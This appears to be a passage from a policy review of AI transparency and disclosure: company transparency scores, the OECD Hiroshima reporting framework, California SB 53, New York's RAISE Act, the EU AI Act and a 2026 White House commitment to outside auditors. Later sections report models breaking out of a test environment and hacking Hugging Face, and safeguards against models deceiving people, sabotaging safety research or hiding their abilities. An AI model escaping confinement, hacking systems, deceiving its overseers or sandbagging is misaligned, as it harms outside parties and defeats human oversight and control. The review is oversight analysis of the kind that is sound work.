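The scores for the White House pledges measured companies against their own promises. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities decide what a company should publish about its foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, and score what they find. Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, companies report on themselves, and nobody scores the reports. Outside scoring seems to produce more detailed disclosure, but neither scheme tests whether the companies' statements are true.

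### How a company wins a point

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scores each company on a single flagship model, using 100 indicators worth one point or none. Thirty-two indicators cover what goes into the model, such as training data, human labour and computing power. Another 33 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 35 cover its distribution, use and effects.

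Two people scored every indicator for every company in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The scorers agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions, compared with 76% for the White House scores, and settled the rest by discussion.

The standard for earning a point has become stricter. In the first two editions, a company could earn the point for describing its model's capabilities by saying little more than that the model generated text. Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically worked on in the later stages of training. To earn a point for a reproducible test, it has to publish the code and prompts.

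A company can also earn some points by saying that it doesn't have the information. For example, if its cloud provider holds the figures on energy use, the company can get the point by saying so and naming the provider. This is reasonable, since a small developer can't publish what it doesn't know, but the public still doesn't get the figures.

Each company sees its draft scores and can respond before they are final. All ten companies replied in 2023, and eight contested some of their scores. In 2025, companies had a week for a first response, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points.

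Giving companies a chance to respond is useful because outside researchers miss information. In 2025 the researchers ran an AI agent alongside their own search for six companies, and the agent found information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. But the chance to respond also rewards companies for the effort they put in, which Wan and colleagues acknowledge has a considerable influence on the scores.

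### Did the 2024 rise last?

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Who compiled the information | The researchers | The companies | 7 companies; the researchers for the other 6 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) came only about six months after the first edition, but the average score was 21 points higher. Companies now wrote their own reports for the index, and each published new information in them on about 17 indicators. Some of this information was substantial, such as how much computing power had gone into training. In other cases, a company won points by clarifying that it had not used human labour to create training data.

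The average score on the index fell by 17 points in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the results, presented this as a general decline. The fall in the average exaggerates that decline, because the indicators had become stricter and the researchers had added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored well below average.

Comparing the same companies across years is fairer. Nine have scores for both 2024 and 2025, and the table shows eight of them. Some of the 2024 scores are calculated from the year-to-year changes that Wan and colleagues report.

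| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who compiled the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Writer |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | The researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Google |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | The researchers |

The ninth company, AI21 Labs, fell slightly to 66, so scores fell for seven of the nine. But Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 and did not in 2025. Reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as much on average as the companies' own, partly because outsiders can't find what a company hasn't published.

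The other six companies in the table averaged 53 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI lost a combined 43 points, while IBM and Writer gained a combined 47. On these figures, the companies mostly moved apart, some becoming much more open and others much less.

Part of the 2024 rise lasted. The six companies scored in every edition of the index averaged 36 in 2023 and 43 in 2025, when the indicators were stricter. Most of that gain came from AI21 Labs, which scored 25 in 2023, and Amazon, which scored 12. OpenAI and Meta scored lower in 2025 than in 2023.

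The clearest evidence of retreat is that some companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. In 2024 AI21 Labs said that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. In 2025 neither company answered the corresponding question about its newer model. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4.

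### Topics that stayed closed

Companies have said little in any edition about their training data, their computing power, or who uses their models and with what effects. In 2025 they scored 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and eight of the 13 companies scored zero. They scored 26% for computing power, 25% for data on use and 29% for impact.

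None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to promote its model. A model can do well on a test simply because the questions were in its training data.

Companies were more open about their models' capabilities than about the risks. Twelve of the 13 published capability evaluations. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results with the model. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. The White House scores showed the same imbalance. Companies may fear that publishing risks would help someone sue them.

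Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about training. Several face copyright lawsuits over their data. Google told the researchers that exact figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. It also said that details about training data could help an attacker poison the data by planting material that corrupts the model.

Google's worries are plausible, but IBM scored every point for disclosing what went into its model, so this kind of disclosure is possible. IBM may have had less to lose by it. IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, while Bommasani and colleagues wrote that models such as GPT-4 cost hundreds of millions. IBM also sells to businesses, which want to know whether a model's training data could get them into legal trouble. IBM's score doesn't show that a frontier developer could publish as much with as little harm to its business.

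### A better score without better conduct

A company could raise its score a good deal by changing only the information on its website, because the index's researchers judge whether a disclosure is specific enough, not whether it is accurate.

The index seems to have changed what some companies published about the security of model weights. The study of the White House pledges found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing relevant on this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of them to do so. The two studies covered different companies, so their counts aren't directly comparable. The scores also don't show whether anyone's weights became harder to steal.

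A company can earn some points on the index only by taking an action, such as releasing a model's weights or running a bug bounty. Companies also set up internal procedures to prepare their answers for the 2024 index. None of this shows whether a company delayed a release or added a safeguard because of its score.

IBM's score of 95 could reflect box-ticking or real openness. Almost all of its answers copied the format of the sample answers the researchers had sent out, so IBM had clearly learned what would win a point. But IBM was also the only company to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce, and it releases its model's weights, so another laboratory can run the same tests and compare the results. This is the nearest equivalent in the index to the second set of accounts that makes reconciliation possible in mining.

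### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 countries issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The code lists 11 actions, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on AI systems. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire on how organisations follow the code.

The code calls for much less disclosure than the index does. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), by the index's researchers, matched the code's transparency provisions to only 12 of the original 100 indicators. None of the 12 concerned what goes into a model.

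*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the original questionnaire, which had 39 questions in seven sections. Topics ranged from identifying risks and securing information to labelling AI-generated content and funding safety research. Organisations could answer at any length, write about one model or their general policies, and mark questions as not applicable.

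The OECD published 25 reports in the first round, which ran through 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon took part, as did large Japanese firms such as NTT and Fujitsu, several tiny consultancies and a Korean preparatory school. Meta and Mistral had helped develop the questionnaire but did not answer it.

The OECD warns on its website that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. Participants can get recognition under a "HAIP Brand". The OECD says that this recognition neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they follow the code, but customers may see the brand without seeing that warning.

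Civil society groups can join a "Partners' Community" that encourages companies to report. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group, joined in October 2025, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Membership gives campaigners much less influence than a seat on an EITI committee.

### What the first reports contained

Bogen and colleagues analysed 24 of the first-round reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed, used or observed the framework. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and most of the answers in them were general and hard to verify. Organisations often didn't make clear whether a practice was already in place or only planned. They described red-teaming their models, but rarely gave error rates or other results that would show whether the testing worked.

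The companies' answers lacked detail partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer with a yes and a few reassuring sentences. On privacy, for example, companies tended to say they had policies but not to explain how they kept personal details out of a model's answers.

Some of the leading developers gave less detail than smaller firms, although they had far more staff to write the reports. Several mostly linked to system cards and policies they had already published. This saves work, but a company can change a linked page later, so a reader can't be sure what the page contained when the company submitted its report.

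OECD (2025) was more favourable, announcing that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The OECD had not checked the developers' reports, so the reports show only that developers say they are taking such steps. The OECD analysis behind the announcement, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, calls its findings preliminary.

Companies that can choose which risks to write about may choose the less awkward ones. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 risks from AI. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample leaves out several leading developers because they are not listed on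 a stock exchange, and they may well write about misalignment more often.

### Why companies took part

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) reports on interviews with staff from 11 of the first 19 participants in the framework. Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Most of the interviewees had written their company's report.

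The companies had different readers in mind. Some wanted international bodies such as the OECD to see that they followed emerging norms. Others wrote for governments, hoping to gain trust and influence future rules. Companies that sell to other businesses wanted to help customers decide whether to buy. Some companies also hoped to improve their reputation with the public, including students looking for jobs. There is nothing wrong with these motives, but nearly all of them give a company a reason to present itself well.

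Many interviewees also said the reports had been useful inside their companies. To answer the questions, they had to get departments to talk to each other and agree on who was responsible for what. This resembles the "technical reforms" that people in the EITI described.

The benefit is believable but modest. Some companies had mostly rearranged information that was already public. Ema and colleagues report better coordination and self-examination, but no case of a company changing a safeguard or a release because of the questionnaire. All the interviewees came from companies that had volunteered, and most were judging their own work.

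The interviewers also presented a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, and some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues largely agreed with them, arguing that crude rankings would put companies off and encourage them to improve their scores at the expense of real transparency.

IBM's use of the index's sample answers suggests that this worry is reasonable. But Bogen and colleagues point out that if nobody compares the reports, a careful company gets little credit. They add that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their weaknesses. They suggest that, even without a ranking, it would help for each company to say which parts of its report an independent auditor has checked, who did the work and what they found.

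### The 2026 round

The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May (OECD, 2026). It has a simpler structure and distinguishes organisations that develop models from those that build applications or only use AI. This should make reports easier to compare. The difficulty of comparing them was one of the main complaints about the first round. More than 50 organisations promised to take part.

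By 19 November the OECD's website listed 35 reports from 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere had all reported, and an unnamed American entry is probably Google's. If so, 16 of the first 25 participants had reported again. Mistral and Amazon had promised reports but were not on the list.

Much of the growth came from organisations that are not developing frontier models. Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had none in the first round. One was from RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Wider participation was an aim of the new version, and a transport operator's account of how it manages AI is useful. But such reports add little to what the public knows about the most capable models.

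Taking part in the Hiroshima reporting is also a poor guide to how open a company is. IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the 2025 index, do not appear in either round, while OpenAI appears in both and scored 35.

The new version added no checking. In October 2026, Saeri and colleagues still called the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". Bogen and colleagues' analysis predates the 2026 reports. In its next review, the OECD plans to cover those it received by 1 September.

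### What public buyers could learn

Unlike a city buying an AI system, readers of the Hiroshima reports may have no particular decision to make. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the "FactSheet", a form that many American cities and counties use when buying AI systems. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, wrote the form, which asks sellers 23 open-ended questions about how their system works, what data it learned from and how well it performs.

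The researchers interviewed nine people from sellers and ten from public agencies, and analysed 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers scored how much the answers disclosed on four topics, using a 1-to-3 scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group.

| | What buyers could often learn | What they usually could not |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool was for, such as reviewing building permits | – |
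| Training data | At best, the general type of data | Where it came from and whom it represented |
| Performance | Claims about time saved | How often the system was wrong, and on what data |

Sixteen of the 39 sellers got the top score on purpose and limits of use, but 22 got the lowest score on training data. One said only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Another seller claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer can learn very little from that figure without knowing what the test contained.

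Sellers said they withheld information because they expected competitors to obtain anything they told a public agency through freedom of information laws. Some also lacked the answers because they had built their product on another company's model. The secrecy about training data that the index finds among large developers therefore also affects cities that buy from those developers' customers.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that such documents can create an appearance of visibility without being verifiable, which responsible governance often requires them to be. The evidence for this is good but limited. A buyer could read a complete, well-written FactSheet and still have no way to test its main claims. The coalition mainly reviews whether the form is complete, which, as with the EITI's data, is weak evidence that it is true.

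The study doesn't show that buyers were misled. It did not test the sellers' claims or track what agencies bought, and some buyers had no interest in technical detail. Most of the sellers interviewed were small firms, so the results may not apply to OpenAI or Google, although Bogen and colleagues found similar gaps in reports from much larger companies.

Buyers and sellers still valued the FactSheets as a way to start a conversation, and one agency found that a seller was more forthcoming once the seller trusted that the questions were not a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that agencies use the form this way and add independent audits, pilots or tests of their own. Unlike ordinary readers of a Hiroshima report, a city can make such tests a condition of the contract.

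## Disclosure required by law in California, New York and the European Union

By the end of 2025, most large American developers were publishing safety frameworks and system cards, though some cards came late and others left out test results. California has since made both compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as an attempt to "convert years of voluntary corporate commitments" into rules the state can enforce. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act also imposes duties.

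### Who must disclose what

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The main duties and all the fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York now uses the same thresholds. The EU column of the table covers the rules for general-purpose models.

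| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | The safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | The same, but the framework must go into detail | A summary of the content used to train the model |
| What only the authorities see | Incident reports within 15 days, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Technical documents and access to the model, on request, and reports of serious incidents |
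| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | The Act doesn't require a framework, but signatories of the EU code promise to follow theirs |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

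The fines differ widely. If a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue broke its own framework once, California could fine it at most $1 million, or 0.01% of that revenue. The European Commission could fine the same company $300 million for a breach of the AI Act. New York's original bill allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature cut both by 90%.

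California fixes one weakness of the White House pledges by requiring a developer to publish its report before or at the same time as it releases the model. A model card published three weeks after release, like Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be a violation if the model was large enough. Coverage also now depends on computing power rather than on whether the company thinks its model is at the frontier. But companies seldom publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders often can't tell which models the law covers.

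The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies its main owners, and requires it to pay a share of the new oversight office's running costs. The office must agree to any change in how often the developer reports on internal risks, whereas California lets the developer set any reasonable schedule.

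### The EU code and who refused it

Developers in the EU must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains. Those with the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The training content summary matters because training data is among the subjects companies have disclosed least about in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires them to disclose anything about it.

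The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign still has the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it meets them. Meta refused to sign that July. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. (The more than 180 signatories that Xinhua mentions belong to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

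Under the safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models send a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They have to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. European authorities can therefore see much more than California's, although the public may be entitled to less than in California.

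### What the laws took from company practice

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but said that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's law contains almost the same passage. Existing frameworks already covered most of the ten subjects that SB 53 requires, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights.

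*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by the academics Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), recommended an approach of "trust but verify". Companies should describe their own risks and safeguards, because they know the technology best, and others should then check what they say. Like the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Rishi Bommasani also led, the report found "systemic opacity in key areas". It recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, third-party evaluations and a system for reporting harm. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* says the new duties in his bill, SB 53, draw on these recommendations.

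SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. Bommasani and colleagues wanted legal protection for outsiders who test models, but the bill provides none. A company must describe its approach to using outside assessors and report how far they were involved, but it could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. The Seoul pledge had the same gap.

SB 53 also leaves out the strictest part of that pledge, the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below its thresholds. A company must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before deciding to release a model, but it doesn't have to state what would make it stop.

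### Which companies wanted a law

Three campaign groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Shen and Lim report in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that Anthropic supported the bill early on but would have preferred a federal law. When it endorsed the bill in September 2025, Anthropic argued that developers might otherwise cut back on disclosure to compete. Total made much the same argument to the SEC about oil payments.

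OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53, according to McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. OpenAI said it was concerned about duplication, and in August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

Industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed its protection for whistleblowers. The new protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a problem by chance has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

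When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, she wrote that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law.

OpenAI changed its position in August 2026, after two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company now wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". The incident gave OpenAI an obvious reason to look cooperative. But OpenAI was also about to spend considerable computing power on stricter monitoring of its own models, and a stronger law could make its rivals commit similar resources. OpenAI may therefore have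 acted like the oil companies that endorsed the EITI and then campaigned to bind their competitors, though this is an inference about its motives.

### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

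OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required models with this rating to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It had concluded from its tests and the judgment of its own experts that this one couldn't. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous, and that it relied on substitutes because it had no definitive test for such independence.

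Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. OpenAI clarified it in the safety report that came with the model.

The state attorney general, who alone can sue for a fine, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public case seems to have followed. The dispute still shows a problem with requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found vague commitments in many frameworks, and a court may struggle to enforce these, so a company that writes loosely runs less risk of a fine.

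Because of SB 53, the Midas Project can allege that OpenAI violated the law, rather than only that it broke a promise. OpenAI also has to be careful about how it replies, because the law prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

### A hack below the reporting threshold

California said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for a report under SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack nonetheless looked like the kind of event that incident reporting is for.

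The reason probably lies in the definition of a "critical safety incident". Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Deception counts if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls and thereby makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model can break into another company's systems without meeting any of these conditions.

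State Senator Scott Wiener told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing California's SB 1047, a broader bill than SB 53, which later became law. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most of the near misses that Kolt and colleagues wanted reported.

The EU did no better at first. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers in July, but the Act's duties had applied to developers for almost a year. The public learned more about the attack from OpenAI's announcement than from any report required by law.

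### Evidence of effect so far

There is very little evidence on whether these laws have changed how companies behave.

The largest American developers had already published frameworks when SB 53 took effect, so counting frameworks reveals little about the law's effect. Anthropic published a new document in December 2025, shortly before the deadline, to comply with the law, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. This is sensible if the company wants to promise more than the law requires, but it also means the company can abandon a promise in the voluntary policy without necessarily facing legal consequences. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though nothing suggests that SB 53 was the cause.

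Under SB 53, a developer can rewrite its legally required framework at any time, and drop promises it made there, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The number of incidents companies have reported is not yet public. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must publish an anonymised summary every year starting in 2027, and New York's office must do so from 2028. If few incidents qualify, readers may learn almost nothing from a summary without names.

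Enforcement in the EU is equally new. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict a model's access to the market. These powers are closer to an external audit than anything in SB 53. But the unit that evaluates the models had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anyone can now file a complaint with the AI Office, and people who work with developers can report violations through a confidential channel. Four months is too short to judge any of this, and the Commission does not seem to have fined a model developer yet.

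### Cost, secrecy and duplication

These laws probably impose modest costs on the companies they cover. A California Assembly analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch", and a system card that contains the required information counts as the report on a new model. Most large developers were already writing such cards. The revenue threshold spares smaller firms from most of the work.

Companies also worry that disclosure will expose their secrets or help attackers. SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, and it exempts incident reports and the summaries of internal risks from public records requests. A company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules are better than the Seoul arrangement because a court could check whether a redaction was justified. But journalists and campaigners,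 who found many of the gaps in the voluntary disclosures, will not see most of what companies send to the state.

President Donald Trump has backed the complaint about duplication. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a light national standard, to avoid "50 discordant State ones", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). So far, the state laws differ little for frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Both states can accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of their own if it is at least as strict.

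The objection that companies will do the minimum is harder to answer. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summed up SB 53's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", then follow it and be honest about it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Because the law can punish a company for breaking its promises but has little power over how weak they are, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less.

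The best reply is that California is collecting evidence for better laws later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, makes this case and calls on the state to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it hears about serious incidents. Some of the contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports, so they are well informed but not entirely detached. The guide also describes the approach as giving government the power to verify what companies claim. ARI, a campaign group, replies that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, and the text of the law supports this. It gives the state no power to test a model or inspect a company, so enforcement depends on whistleblowers, journalists and the attorney general's suspicions.

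### The first state laws on audits

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes laws that Illinois, California and Virginia passed in 2026. Only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo an audit.

| Law | What it does | Must developers undergo an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires a yearly independent audit, with rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results | Yes |
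| California SB 813 | Sets up a system for approving auditors, with criteria due by May 2027 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence, from 2029 | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a state commission to study how to license auditors | No |

SB 813 gives companies a mild incentive to volunteer for audits. A court can consider an audit when deciding whether a company is liable for harm from an AI system, but the audit does not settle the question (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

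The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised legislators on some of these bills, compares AI auditors to accounting firms and argues that the fear of ruin keeps auditors honest. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. Because the firm approved them despite that risk, the example also supports the worry that fear of ruin is not enough. An AI auditor that depends on a few large developers for its income would be in a similar position, with less settled standards to work from.

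California may go further. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations by mid-November on compulsory verification and on auditors based inside the companies. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes a bill called the Assure Act, which would place outside safety auditors in the major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. The bill was still a proposal as of 7 December.

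## The 2026 White House commitment to outside auditors

While California considered placing auditors inside the major AI companies, the White House got six companies to promise to hire their own. President Donald Trump and the companies' leaders signed the commitment on 29 September 2026. Under it, an outsider is to check whether a company's own safety controls work. This is much closer to an external audit than the 2023 pledges, under which companies were to let outside experts attack their models in search of flaws.

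### One document with two names

The signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes or paraphrases most of the text. Other reports, including Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump published the document, one page of text and one of signatures, on Truth Social.

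"Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump signed an executive order the same day to replace the older term in government usage (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The accord therefore applies to frontier models that the companies already train and sell, not just to future systems more intelligent than people.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Later lists name SpaceX in place of xAI because SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, acquired xAI in February 2026. All six companies had also made the Seoul pledge, but the other 14 Seoul signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and all the Chinese and European developers, did not sign.

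### Four layers of control

Each company promises to set up four layers of "controls and audits".

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The areas to watch include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company also makes sure that its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
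3. An independent "external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer may matter as much as the auditor. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that is right, OpenAI had people who saw the danger but lacked someone senior who would act on their warnings. Executives can ignore an auditor just as easily, so it helps if the auditor also reports to directors who don't work for those executives.

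A committee's power will vary by company. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that breaks the promise may hurt its reputation, but the government can't fine it for that. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers.

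A company could make the promise more binding by writing the outside audit into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. The state could then fine the company for not following through. This is an inference from the California law, and the accord doesn't ask companies to add the audit to their frameworks. The company could also remove the promise later, as long as it published a justification.

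The accord allows for legislation. The companies wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", but that they would carry them out regardless.

### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates. In early October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton chaired the SEC in December 2020, when it adopted its third rule on disclosing oil companies' payments.

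After meeting with the task force, the companies agreed to a timetable, which the White House published on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | What each company must do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
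| End of December 2026 | Make public a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and review compliance |

The Seoul pledge suggests that deadlines help, since most of the frameworks that followed it appeared close to its deadline. But the dates in the White House commitment mostly concern preparations. Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one in December and still have no completed audit a year later.

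The order of the deadlines is also odd, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will presumably check. There may be a good reason for this, since an experienced auditor can point out early that a standard is too vague to test. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be checking its own work.

December also brought another set of principles for AI, the Dumfries House Principles.

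### What the companies have left open

The table combines the text of the accord with the December timetable.

| Question | What the companies agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks and pays the auditor? | Each company hires its own | What counts as independent, and whether managers or the board committee make the choice |
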